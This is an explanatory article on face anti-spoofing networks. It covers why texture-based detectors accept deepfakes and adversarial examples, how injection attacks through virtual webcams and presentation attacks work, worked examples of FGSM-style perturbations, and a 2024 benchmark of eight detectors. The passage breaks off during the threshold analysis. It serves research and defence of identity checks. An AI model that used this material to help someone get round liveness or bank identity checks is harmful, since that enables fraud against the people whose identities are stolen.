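# How deepfakes and adversarial examples fool texture-based face anti-spoofing networks

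## Face anti-spoofing and the attacks it faces

Face anti-spoofing, also called liveness detection, is the task of deciding whether a face image comes from a live person in front of the camera or from an imitation, such as a printed photograph, a video on a phone screen, a mask or a computer-generated picture. Face recognition software needs this separate check because it measures only how closely two faces resemble each other, and a good photograph of a person can match that person's face.

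Face anti-spoofing has become more important as identity checks have moved online. Remote verification is now a standard requirement for banking, government benefits and border control, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). Many anti-spoofing detectors are convolutional neural networks that assess the fine texture of an image. Researchers have fooled such networks into accepting deepfakes (faces that a neural network has synthesised or altered) and adversarial examples (images carrying a small computed change) as live. It is not obvious how far realistic texture explains these failures.

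### One bank sign-up, from camera to decision

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO asks applicants for a photo ID, such as a passport, and then for a selfie to verify it. In a typical check of this kind, the phone turns the light on its sensor into an image file, and the bank's app sends the file to a server.

Face detection comes first. It locates a face in the frame and usually crops and straightens it. It detects a face on a poster as easily as a live one. Anti-spoofing software then scores the crop, and the session ends if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. If the selfie passes, face matching converts it and the ID portrait into lists of numbers called templates and measures how close the two lists are. The bank then opens the account, refuses, or hands the case to an employee.

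Anti-spoofing usually runs before recognition, so that only genuine samples reach the matcher (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, *Virtual camera detection*, 2025). Some systems run the two side by side and combine their scores, which Yu, Qin and colleagues call parallel fusion in *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021).

NIST, the US standards agency, sets very different error limits for the two checks in *Identity Proofing Requirements*. A matcher may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. For impostors who present an imitation, the acceptance rate must be below 7 in 100. A compliant system can therefore be several hundred times more likely to admit a competent forgery than a random stranger.

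In 2026, prosecutors in Amsterdam described a case in which the whole sequence failed. They told the court that a man had opened 46 ABN AMRO accounts in other people's names, using real identity documents and doctored images of his own face. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that some of the documents came from people who had answered an advert for a flat. The man said he knew nothing of the deepfakes. Van Dijke's *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (2026) reported in June that he was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. The scheme was exposed because one application paired a woman's ID with a selfie of a man, a much cruder error than a flaw in skin texture.

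### Two routes into the system

Dutch News did not report how the doctored images reached the bank, but they could have done so in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds an imitation up to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds an image or video into the system in place of the camera's output.

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from the European standards committee CEN, defines injection as an attack in which the attacker replaces the capture device's recorded sample before the system extracts features from it. Its example is a deepfake video delivered through a virtual webcam, which is software that imitates a camera. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* that an attacker who controls the device can easily set up a virtual webcam, and that the operating system can't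 authenticate the source of the images.

Attackers can use a deepfake in either kind of attack. If an attacker plays a synthetic video of a victim on a tablet and points the bank's app at the screen, that is a presentation attack. The tablet displays the video on a grid of coloured dots, and the camera samples its light with another grid. The two grids can interfere and leave wavy bands known as moiré. The glass may also add glare, the colours may shift, and the tablet's edge may appear in the frame. A print adds ink dots and paper grain instead. These are all recapture traces, which come from photographing an image, whatever the image shows.

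If the attacker injects the same video, the file still carries any flaws that the generating network left in it, but nothing from a screen, a sheet of paper or a second lens. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, makes the same distinction, noting that injection can bypass whatever a check assumes about physical material, recapture and sensors. An attacker can also inject an ordinary photograph or video of the victim, which shows real skin texture. Xu and colleagues call this digital replay and note that such material contains no artefacts at all.

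Liveness detection may itself have pushed attackers to bypass the camera. Kévin Carta, who directs the test laboratory CLR Labs, said in a talk that the best liveness systems easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to try another route (Biometric Update, *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*). Face matching does not stop these attacks, because the matcher compares whatever image it receives. NIST says liveness checks offer some protection, because the forged image must still pass them, but considers them insufficient on their own.

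One alternative is to test the camera instead of the image. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Verigram, had a web page request unusual frame sizes from the camera and timed the response. In one pair of sessions, a real camera took more than fifty times as long as a virtual one for four of six requests, presumably because hardware has to reconfigure itself. They trained classifiers on such measurements from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The attacks included ready-made footage and live face swaps, in which a real camera films the attacker and software replaces the face before the video reaches the web page. Live swaps are difficult for any detector that looks for signs of a genuine sensor, because a genuine sensor recorded the scene.

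Formal testing has been slower to cover injection attacks. The main international standard for testing, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device. An ISO/IEC counterpart for injection is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). European rules for identity proofing already require independent injection tests.

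### How a live-or-spoof network works

A computer stores a color photograph as three grids of brightness numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides filters across those grids. Each filter is a grid of numbers, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products.

If a filter's three rows are all −1, 0, 1, the products cancel on an evenly lit patch of cheek and the sum is 0. On a patch where brightness rises from 100 in the left column to 160 in the right, the sum is 3 × 60 = 180, so this filter responds to vertical edges. Others respond to spots, grain or fine stripes. The network keeps the positive sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and passes the resulting maps to another layer of filters, which respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. After many layers, it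 outputs one number between 0 and 1, here the estimated probability p that the face is live.

Developers collect images labeled "live" or "spoof", and a training program uses them to adjust the filter values. The usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy. For a live face the loss is −ln(p), and for a spoof it is −ln(1 − p). If the network gives a live face p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. The program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each filter value, and slightly adjusts every value in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. One public collection that Yu and colleagues list, CelebA-Spoof, has 156,384 live images and 469,153 spoofs from 10,177 people.

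This procedure does not specify which differences between live and spoof images matter. If most spoof images in the collection include the edge of a screen, a filter that detects screen edges lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues give this as an example of an "unfaithful" clue. The loss also covers only the imitations that somebody photographed and labelled, so a network trained on prints and screens has not been trained to reject a clean digital face.

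### Deepfakes and adversarial examples

Deepfakes come in three main forms. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head and keeps the second person's movements, so an attacker can blink and turn while wearing the victim's features. Reenactment animates a picture of the victim with someone else's expressions and movements. Whole-face synthesis generates the face of a person who doesn't exist, which suits an attacker who wants to enrol an invented identity and can supply supporting documents. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the liveness detector to use any of these methods. They aim to make a convincing face, and if the detector accepts it, that may be because its texture is convincing too.

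An adversarial example works differently, because the attacker computes it against a network. Write x for the image, f for the network and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, one small number for each pixel value, that solves:

minimise L(f(x + δ), "live") over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

This attack reverses training by keeping the network's filters fixed and changing the image to get the label the attacker wants. The bound ε, often a few steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, keeps the change hard to notice and usually leaves the face similar enough for the matcher to accept.

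The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent iterates this with smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing any pixel value that has changed by more than ε in total back within that limit.

Such small changes can flip a decision because their effects add up. To a first approximation, one full step lowers the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixel values, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of these values. Each change lowers the loss only slightly, but they all act in the same direction. The formula doesn't require realistic skin, so a perturbation can cause the network to classify a plain photograph of a print as a live face. This is a reason to doubt that texture realism accounts for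 every failure.

Computing that gradient directly requires the network's weights, which the attacker has in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the outputs, and must either query the system repeatedly or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also fools the target. Largely for this reason, Xu and colleagues rate digital adversarial attacks as unlikely in practice, but deepfakes and presentation attacks as highly likely. They based these ratings on their own judgement, without counting real incidents.

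### Counting the errors

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a detector accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces that it rejects. ACER is the average of the two.

Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 live faces, and the detector accepts every image whose live score exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold changes between the rows below.

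| Threshold | Attacks accepted | Live faces rejected | APCER | BPCER | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% | 10.25% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 120 | 2% | 12% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 stops 60 more attacks but turns away 90 more real customers. A bank might well accept that for large transfers but not for a loyalty card. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, calls any performance claim meaningless without its threshold. ACER also needs careful interpretation, because a detector that accepts everything has an APCER of 100% and a BPCER of 0%, which gives it an ACER of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

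AUC, the area under the curve that plots these trade-offs, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen live face. The test above has 1,000 × 1,000 = one million such pairs, and if the detector ranks 980,000 of them correctly, its AUC is 0.98. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUC doesn't guarantee safe decisions. If a new camera raises every score, the ranking can stay the same while most attacks move above a threshold chosen for the old camera.

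Pooling different attacks into one APCER can also hide a kind of attack that a system never detects. ISO/IEC defines the rate separately for each kind of imitation, and does not list ACER among its terms, although research papers routinely report it. The standard gives an example with ten kinds of imitation and two systems. The first system detects every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of the attacks of each kind. The standard ranks the first system lower for security, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time.

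## What convolutional detectors learn from skin texture

A texture cue is a local pattern of pixel brightness, such as the grain of skin, the dots of a print or the moiré bands from a screen. Anti-spoofing researchers first designed measurements of these cues by hand, and later trained neural networks to learn them.

### From hand-made descriptors to learned filters

The local binary pattern is a common hand-designed measure of texture. A program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each that is darker. The eight digits form a code, and the program counts how often each code occurs across the face. Smooth skin and dotted print produce different counts, which a simple classifier can learn to separate.

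Yang, Lei and Li (2014), in *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*, let a convolutional network find the patterns instead of designing features by hand, which they believed nobody had tried for this task. They copied the network design that had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, trained it on small face images and passed its features to a standard classifier. Their first test collection, CASIA, has 600 videos of 50 people, with attacks that use bent photographs, photographs with parts cut out, and screens. They reported the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. The network's lowest rate was 4.64%, compared with 21.59% for the best hand-made features.

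The network did far worse on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues trained it on CASIA and tested it on Replay-Attack, another collection of prints and screens. They used the half total error rate, which averages the two kinds of error as ACER does, at a threshold chosen on separate data. When the images showed only the face, the average error was 51.9%, no better than guessing. Training on Replay-Attack and testing on CASIA gave 46.2%. With wider crops that included some background, the best results fell to 23.8% and 38.1%, respectively, because the crops showed cues such as the edges of a photograph. Yang and colleagues concluded that the task is to classify the region where a fake face appears rather than the face itself.

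So what the network had learned from skin in one collection was almost useless in the other, although both contained the same broad kinds of attack. When trained on the two collections together, it learned both sets of cues, averaging 8.1% error on CASIA and 1.6% on Replay-Attack.

### A spoof as a live face plus noise

Jourabloo, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Face De-Spoofing*, started from how a spoof image comes about. They wrote x for the spoof image and x̂ for the live face underneath it:

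x = Ax̂ + n = x̂ + N(x̂), where N(x̂) = (A − I)x̂ + n

Here A is a matrix that degrades the original image, I is the matrix that leaves an image unchanged, and n is added noise. N(x̂) is therefore the total change that the print or screen made to the face image. Inks and screens reproduce a narrower range of colours than the original and blur fine detail by using several dots to approximate one pixel. A represents both of these effects, and n represents reflections and moiré.

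To see spoof noise directly, Jourabloo and colleagues made a print and a screen replay of one high-quality live image, aligned each with the original and took the difference. They then applied a Fourier transform to the difference images, which breaks an image into wave patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). The results showed sharp peaks at a few high frequencies, as a regular grid of dots would produce, and a strong low-frequency component, which they linked to colour distortion and display artefacts. They concluded that spoof noise is repetitive and covers the whole image.

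An ordinary spoof photograph comes without a matching live original, so the network was trained with constraints rather than correct answers for the noise. One part of the network estimates the noise and subtracts it. A second part, already trained to detect spoofs, checks that the resulting image is classified as live, and a third checks that it looks like a real photograph. For live inputs, training pushes the estimated noise towards zero.

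The full system had an ACER of 1.5% on the first protocol of OULU-NPU, a phone video dataset. That protocol tests unfamiliar lighting. Without the penalty for finding noise in live faces, the ACER rose to 5.24%. Dropping the term that rewarded repetitive noise made no difference at this resolution, but training on high-resolution crops of the cheek failed without it. The regular dot pattern seems to matter mainly when the image is sharp enough to show it.

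### Central difference convolution

A change of lighting alters every pixel value in a face, while the small differences between neighbouring pixels change much less. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Searching Central Difference Convolutional Networks for Face Anti-Spoofing*, built a filter around this fact, and called the resulting network CDCN. For a pixel at position p₀, the filter's output is:

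y(p₀) = θ · Σ w(pₙ) · [x(p₀ + pₙ) − x(p₀)] + (1 − θ) · Σ w(pₙ) · x(p₀ + pₙ)

The sums run over the positions pₙ in a small neighbourhood, usually three by three, and w holds the filter's learned values. The first term subtracts the central pixel from each neighbour before weighting it, so it responds to local variation and gives zero on any patch of uniform brightness. The second term is the ordinary convolution from the previous section, which also responds to brightness. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

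A row of three pixels is enough to see the effect. Let all three weights be 1 and θ be 0.7.

| Pixels | Ordinary term | Difference term | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live skin: 121, 122, 121 | 364 | −2 | 107.8 |
| Recaptured skin: 126, 118, 127 | 371 | 17 | 123.2 |
| Live skin in brighter light: 161, 162, 161 | 484 | −2 | 143.8 |

With ordinary convolution, recapture changes the output by 7 and brighter light changes it by 120. In the combined version, recapture changes it by 15.4 and brighter light by 36. Lighting still has a larger effect than the texture change from recapture, but the ratio falls from about 17 to about 2.3.

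Yu and colleagues rearrange their formula into an ordinary convolution that subtracts θ times the sum of the weights from the central weight. The new filter therefore adds no parameters, and for θ below 1, an ordinary filter can compute anything it can. Its advantage must come from making local differences easier to learn.

CDCN is also trained to output a 32 by 32 map of depth values instead of a single probability. For a live face, the correct map is a face-shaped relief estimated by another program. For a spoof it is all zeros, since a sheet of paper or a screen is flat. Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018), in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing*, had argued that this kind of target helps steer networks away from incidental cues such as screen edges. But an ordinary camera doesn't measure depth, so the network has to infer it from the picture, and they wrote that it does so partly from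 subtle texture.

On the same OULU-NPU protocol, the ACER was 3.8% with ordinary convolution (θ = 0) and 1.0% at θ = 0.7. It rose to 6.9% on the hardest protocol, which changes the lighting, camera and spoof material together. Training on CASIA and testing on Replay-Attack gave an error of 15.5%, a large improvement on 2014, but the reverse test still gave 32.6%. Yu and colleagues also tested CDCN on nine types of attack, leaving each out of training in turn. The AUC was at least 0.98 on eight of them, but only 0.71 on the printed photographs in one collection. All of these attacks were prints and screens. The next section covers CDCN's results on deepfakes and adversarial noise.

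Texture is still central to newer designs. In *Multi-Stream CNN with Attention for Single-Image Face Spoofing Detection*, Klinowski and Kordos (2026) built a network with four parallel branches that examine local texture, colour, wider context and frequency. On CelebA-Spoof, the texture branch alone classified 98.82% of images correctly, while the frequency branch classified 71.91% correctly and varied widely between runs. All four together reached 99.37%, so the other three added about half a percentage point. Frequency information can still be useful, because small filters applied to the pixels also respond to fine repeating patterns.

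The final version of this network accepted 1.85% of the attacks in CelebA-Spoof and 5.65% in a smaller collection gathered from many contributors. Klinowski and Kordos trained and tested it on the same collection each time and left tests across collections to future work. Twelve years after the first convolutional detector, high accuracy on familiar data is common, but it is weak evidence that a detector will catch unfamiliar attacks.

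### A detector small enough to check by hand

Consider a detector that reads one row of five pixels, squares the difference between each pixel and the next, and adds up the squares:

S = (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + (x₄ − x₃)² + (x₅ − x₄)²

It treats strong variation between neighbours as a sign of print dots or a screen grid, and calls anything above 50 a spoof.

| Row | Pixels | Score | Decision |
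|---|---|---|---|
| Live skin | 120, 121, 122, 121, 120 | 4 | live |
| Recaptured skin | 120, 126, 118, 127, 119 | 245 | spoof |
| Smooth synthetic skin | 120, 121, 121, 122, 122 | 2 | live |
| Recaptured skin after an attack | 120, 122, 122, 123, 123 | 5 | live |

The detector gets the first two rows right. It accepts the synthetic row because nobody printed that face or showed it on a screen. The synthetic row doesn't have to resemble live skin closely, and it is smoother than the live row.

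In the last row, an attacker has changed the recaptured pixels by at most 4 brightness levels each, lowering the peaks and raising the dips. The fast gradient sign method would make almost the same changes, but it would also raise the first pixel to 124, and the score would again be 5. With a limit of 2 levels per pixel, the lowest possible score is 61, so the row would still fail. In a real image, the attacker can change far more pixels.

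This toy example ignores that prints can also blur detail, so too little texture can be a spoof cue as well. Jourabloo and colleagues list blurring and the loss of high-frequency information among the effects of recapture. A blurred print might give the row 120, 120, 121, 121, 121, which scores 1 and passes.

Suppose the designer adds a lower limit and accepts only scores from 3 to 50. The blurred print now fails, and so does the synthetic face, although the designer never considered deepfakes. The attacked row still passes with its score of 5. A live face slightly out of focus could also score below 3 and be rejected.

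A detector that measures skin texture more accurately can stop a synthetic face whose texture is wrong, but it is much less effective against an adversarial example because the attacker can compute a new perturbation against the updated detector.

### Absence of recapture is not evidence of life

The toy illustrates a general objection to these detectors. A network trained only on print and screen attacks can do well by checking for the absence of recapture traces, but other things besides live people also lack those traces.

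The 2018 noise model treats a live face as an image with zero noise (N = 0) and measures how far an input departs from that. Injected deepfakes and stolen digital photographs carry no recapture traces, so their N should also be close to zero. Realistic texture can't be what separates these two inputs from a spoof in such a model, because the model doesn't measure whether the skin is real.

Ming, Visani and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* that texture-based methods can catch prints, screens and crude masks, but that a high-quality mask that imitates the surface of skin may also fool them. A mask need not carry dots or moiré either, because it isn't a recaptured image.

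Training penalises errors on live faces as well as on spoofs, so a network could learn how live skin looks through a phone camera and reject whatever looks different. A network that has learned to treat missing skin detail as a sign of a spoof, because some prints are blurred, might also reject a smooth deepfake.

Finding out which of these a given network has learned requires testing it. The objection is strongest if generated skin resembles live skin on the cues that separate live faces from prints and screens, so it helps to know how generated skin differs from real skin.

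### Measuring generated skin

In *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild*, Liu, Qi and Torr (2020) trained a convolutional network to distinguish real faces from faces generated by two generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real photographs. The convolutional network classified more than 99.9% of the faces correctly, while twenty human participants classified between 64% and 79% correctly, depending on the set.

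When given only a patch of the left cheek, the network still scored above 99.6%, and removing colour made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped to between 72% and 79% after a filter smoothed away the fine texture but kept colours and larger shapes. This is direct evidence that the network used skin texture to recognise generated faces.

To describe the difference, Liu and colleagues measured texture contrast between pixels at various distances from each other. Apart from a scaling constant, texture contrast equals the toy detector's score, which is the sum of squared brightness differences between pairs of pixels over all the skin patches.

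| Distance between pixels | Real faces (CelebA-HQ) | StyleGAN | PGGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.68 | 4.92 | 6.45 |
| 5 | 61.52 | 47.40 | 58.20 |
| 20 | 237.30 | 193.49 | 226.40 |

StyleGAN faces had 57% as much contrast between adjacent pixels as real faces. Liu and colleagues suggest that convolutional generators make the values of nearby pixels too strongly correlated. A detector that checks only for excess contrast would accept these faces more readily than real ones, as the toy detector does. One that also treats missing detail as evidence of a fake might catch them.

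These results are evidence against a simple version of the texture explanation. The skin in StyleGAN images was realistic enough to fool many people, but its texture was measurably wrong, and a network with the right training data easily detected the difference. An anti-spoofing network that accepts such a face may be failing to use this difference. But shrinking and compressing the images cut the detecting network's performance by up to 22%, and its accuracy on images from some unfamiliar GANs was only 64% to 75%.

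Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Most research on their texture uses frequency spectra, which show how much of an image's variation is coarse and how much is fine. In natural photographs, the variation weakens fairly steadily as the scale gets finer.

Several studies found that diffusion images have too little fine detail. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that they are usually smoother than real photographs and that the gap widens towards high frequencies. Using more denoising steps narrows the gap, so an attacker who runs more of them can get a closer match. That paper covers images in general, but *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026), whose data include celebrity faces, describes a similar shortage in inversion, a technique that turns an existing picture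 into noise and generates a new picture from that noise.

Editing a small part of a photograph can smooth the rest. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) examined inpainting, in which a model fills in a selected region. Many such models compress and reconstruct the whole picture, which weakened fine detail even outside the selected region. As a result, the spectra of real patches came to resemble those of generated ones. A detector that relies on total fine detail would have trouble identifying which part of such a face was real, although it might still detect that the whole image was too smooth.

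Other measurements differ. *CAMME* (2025) found that the average spectra of images from two diffusion models, ADM and GLIDE, closely resembled those of real images, while GAN images had more energy at high frequencies. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion images often shifted towards high frequencies. The studies used different generators, subjects and ways of computing a spectrum, and an average over whole scenes may not match a measurement on cheeks. These results give no reason to expect a single fixed threshold on fine detail to separate generated faces from real ones.

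In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), human annotators inspected 100 faces from each of five generators and recorded visible flaws.

| Generator | Type | Faces with overly smooth skin | Faces with abnormal skin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | none | 1–20% |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN | none | over 50% |
| GRAM-HD | GAN | none | over 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | diffusion | over 50% | over 50% |
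| GPT-5 | multimodal language model | 1–20% | none |

The StyleGAN3 faces often had tiny oval or diamond shapes in the skin, which were clear only under magnification. No annotator found overly smooth skin in the GAN faces, though Liu, Qi and Torr had measured low contrast in faces from an earlier StyleGAN. Skin with unusual statistics can evidently still look normal to a person.

Each annotator labelled only one generator's images, so some of the differences between generators may come from the annotators. One of the researchers reviewed all the labels, which should reduce the problem. In a separate experiment, untrained participants correctly classified about 88% to 89% of the faces in a test that mixed real faces with Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, but only 57% to 58% when the fake faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator.

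Generated skin tends to differ from real skin in ways that depend on the generator, so perfect texture is unlikely to explain most acceptances. It is more plausible that the network accepts generated skin because its flaws differ from those the network learned to look for in prints and screens.

### Do convolutional networks prefer texture?

Researchers often attribute texture-based failures to a general tendency of convolutional networks to rely on texture. The usual evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They used software that repaints one picture with the texture of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and then compared how people and networks classified them.

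Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Those of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, matched the texture 77.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also retrained the same design on pictures they had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. Its answers then matched the shape 81% of the time. The network's reliance on texture therefore depended heavily on how useful texture was in the training data.

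Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of that experiment. The repainting spread the second object's texture over the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image. It also carried over colours and pieces of outline, so the network might have been responding to those when it gave a "texture" answer. The human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More generally, when two cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is more prominent, even if it doesn't depend on that cue in normal pictures.

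They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed the texture with an edge-preserving filter and disrupted shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up local parts.

| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
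|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape disrupted | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76% | 28% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Shuffling square pieces of an image leaves the texture within each piece intact, so a network that needed only texture should have done much better than 28%.

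The comparison between texture and shape is less even than the table suggests. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, which may themselves confuse a network. The paper acknowledges that its methods only reduce each cue and can introduce artefacts. Its result weakens the claim that convolutional networks naturally favour texture, but it doesn't establish how much less texture matters than shape.

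Training mattered in both studies, and Burgert and colleagues also found large differences between tasks. In medical images, removing colour usually reduced performance the most. In aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing form repeating patterns, smoothing the texture reduced performance substantially. Burgert and colleagues did not test anti-spoofing, but a live face and a good print of it have nearly the same shape, so shape is much less useful for anti-spoofing than for identifying animals. If an anti-spoofing network relies on texture, the task probably explains this better than any built-in preference.

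A detector also doesn't have to rely on the finest texture. When Jourabloo and colleagues applied their strongest blur to the input of their 2018 detector, its ACER rose from 1.5% to 4.89%. Shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels across raised it to 5.27%. The errors more than tripled, which confirms that fine detail mattered, but the detector still made about 95% of its decisions correctly. Much of its evidence must have survived the blur, probably including the colour distortion that they had found in prints and screens. An injected deepfake could pass such a detector partly because its colours had never been through a printer or a second screen, regardless of how well it reproduced pores.

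## A 2024 test of open detectors on deepfakes, adversarial noise and unaltered photographs

In 2024, Xu and colleagues at AWS AI Labs tested which cues eight detectors rely on by giving them images that lacked some of those cues. They began with ordinary prints and screen replays, then tried three kinds of image that an attacker could inject: face swaps, spoof photographs with adversarial noise added, and unaltered pictures of real people.

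### The detectors, and how they did on prints and screens

All eight detectors judge one image at a time. Three come from published research on presentation attacks:

- CDCN is the network with central difference filters. Its designers had not released trained weights, so Xu and colleagues trained it themselves on the phone videos of OULU-NPU.
- SAFAS uses a small residual network. Its training method keeps data from different collections apart but makes the change from live to spoof look the same in each. The group trained it on CASIA, Replay-Attack and a similar collection called MSU-MFSD.
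- MDFAS aims to learn from new data without forgetting the old. They downloaded it ready-made and had little information about its training data.

A fourth, CADDM, is a deepfake detector that searches for local artefacts. The other four use ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. R50-OULU was trained only on the prints and replays in OULU-NPU and reached an AUC of 99.97% on its test images. R50-FF was trained only on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated YouTube videos, and reached 99.46% there. R50-OULU-FF was trained on both collections. The last, a fused detector, runs R50-OULU and R50-FF separately and multiplies their live scores.

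The table gives each detector's ACER on the attacks in OULU-NPU and in SiW, a collection of 4,478 videos of 165 people with varied poses, distances and expressions.

| Detector | Training data | ACER, OULU-NPU | ACER, SiW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN | OULU-NPU | 8.8% | 31.2% |
| MDFAS | unknown | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| SAFAS | three older print-and-screen collections | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| R50-OULU | OULU-NPU | 0.7% | 5.6% |
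| CADDM | deepfakes | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| R50-FF | FaceForensics++ | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| R50-OULU-FF | OULU-NPU and FaceForensics++ | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Fused pair | one network for each collection | 0.7% | 5.6% |

A plain ResNet-50 beat the specialised CDCN on both collections, but the copy of CDCN in this study may be a weak one. CDCN's designers had reported an ACER between 1.0% and 6.9% on OULU-NPU, depending on the protocol. The copy's later results under attack may therefore not hold for the published network.

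MDFAS accepted between 1% and 4% of presentation attacks, so an attacker who keeps trying could still get through. Xu and colleagues convert these rates to 25 to 100 attempts per success, which assumes that attempts are independent. But someone who holds up the same print in the same light will probably get a similar score each time.

The two networks trained only on deepfakes performed close to chance on prints and screens, and CADDM accepted every attack in SiW. This is unsurprising, since a print of a genuine photograph contains no manipulated face. *Spectra* (2026), which applies a deepfake-detection design to anti-spoofing, attributes deepfakes and spoofs to fundamentally different processes. It reports that the design works for both without architectural changes, but only after training on anti-spoofing data.

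### Face swaps

The deepfakes came from two collections that share much of their footage. For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) downloaded 1,000 YouTube videos and altered the faces with automatic tools, some based on computer graphics and others on neural networks. For *DeeperForensics-1.0*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) filmed 100 paid actors in a studio and used a neural network to swap their faces onto the same 1,000 videos. The 2024 test used the "standard" test set from *DeeperForensics-1.0*, which pairs these swaps with the YouTube originals.

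| Detector | FaceForensics++: fakes accepted | FaceForensics++: real faces rejected | DeeperForensics: fakes accepted | DeeperForensics: real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-OULU | 31.3% | 65.7% | 91.7% | 5.6% |
| SAFAS | not reported | not reported | 22.3% | 39.0% |
| CADDM | 0.2% | 0.9% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| R50-FF | 2.7% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 79.5% |
| R50-OULU-FF | 1.9% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
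| Fused pair | 15.3% | 15.6% | 91.6% | 5.6% |

Xu and colleagues give no deepfake results for CDCN or MDFAS.

R50-OULU, which was nearly perfect on its own prints and replays, accepted 91.7% of the DeeperForensics fakes as live. It also accepted 94.4% of the real faces in the same test, so it was letting almost everything through. On FaceForensics++ it accepted 31.3% of the fakes and only 34.3% of the real faces. In both tests the acceptance rate was about three percentage points higher for real faces than for fakes, and the ACER was about 48.5%. The score was almost no use for telling whether a face had been swapped.

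Stricter thresholds don't help. When R50-OULU accepts only 10% of the fakes, it rejects 94.0% of the real faces in DeeperForensics and 88.2% in FaceForensics++, compared with 90% for random scores.

The thresholds probably explain much of why most fakes passed in one test and failed in the other. For the deepfakes, Xu and colleagues seem to have chosen each detector's threshold separately on each collection. On both collections, the ACER they report for each detector is, to within rounding, the lowest of those at the thresholds they list, and a threshold carried over from OULU-NPU would not give the lowest ACER every time. Their description of the method suggests that each detector kept one threshold across tests, since they write that they used the threshold with the best ACER and rescaled the scores on OULU-NPU so that it fell near 0.5. At least one result on SiW does fit that description,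 because SAFAS could have done better there with a different threshold.

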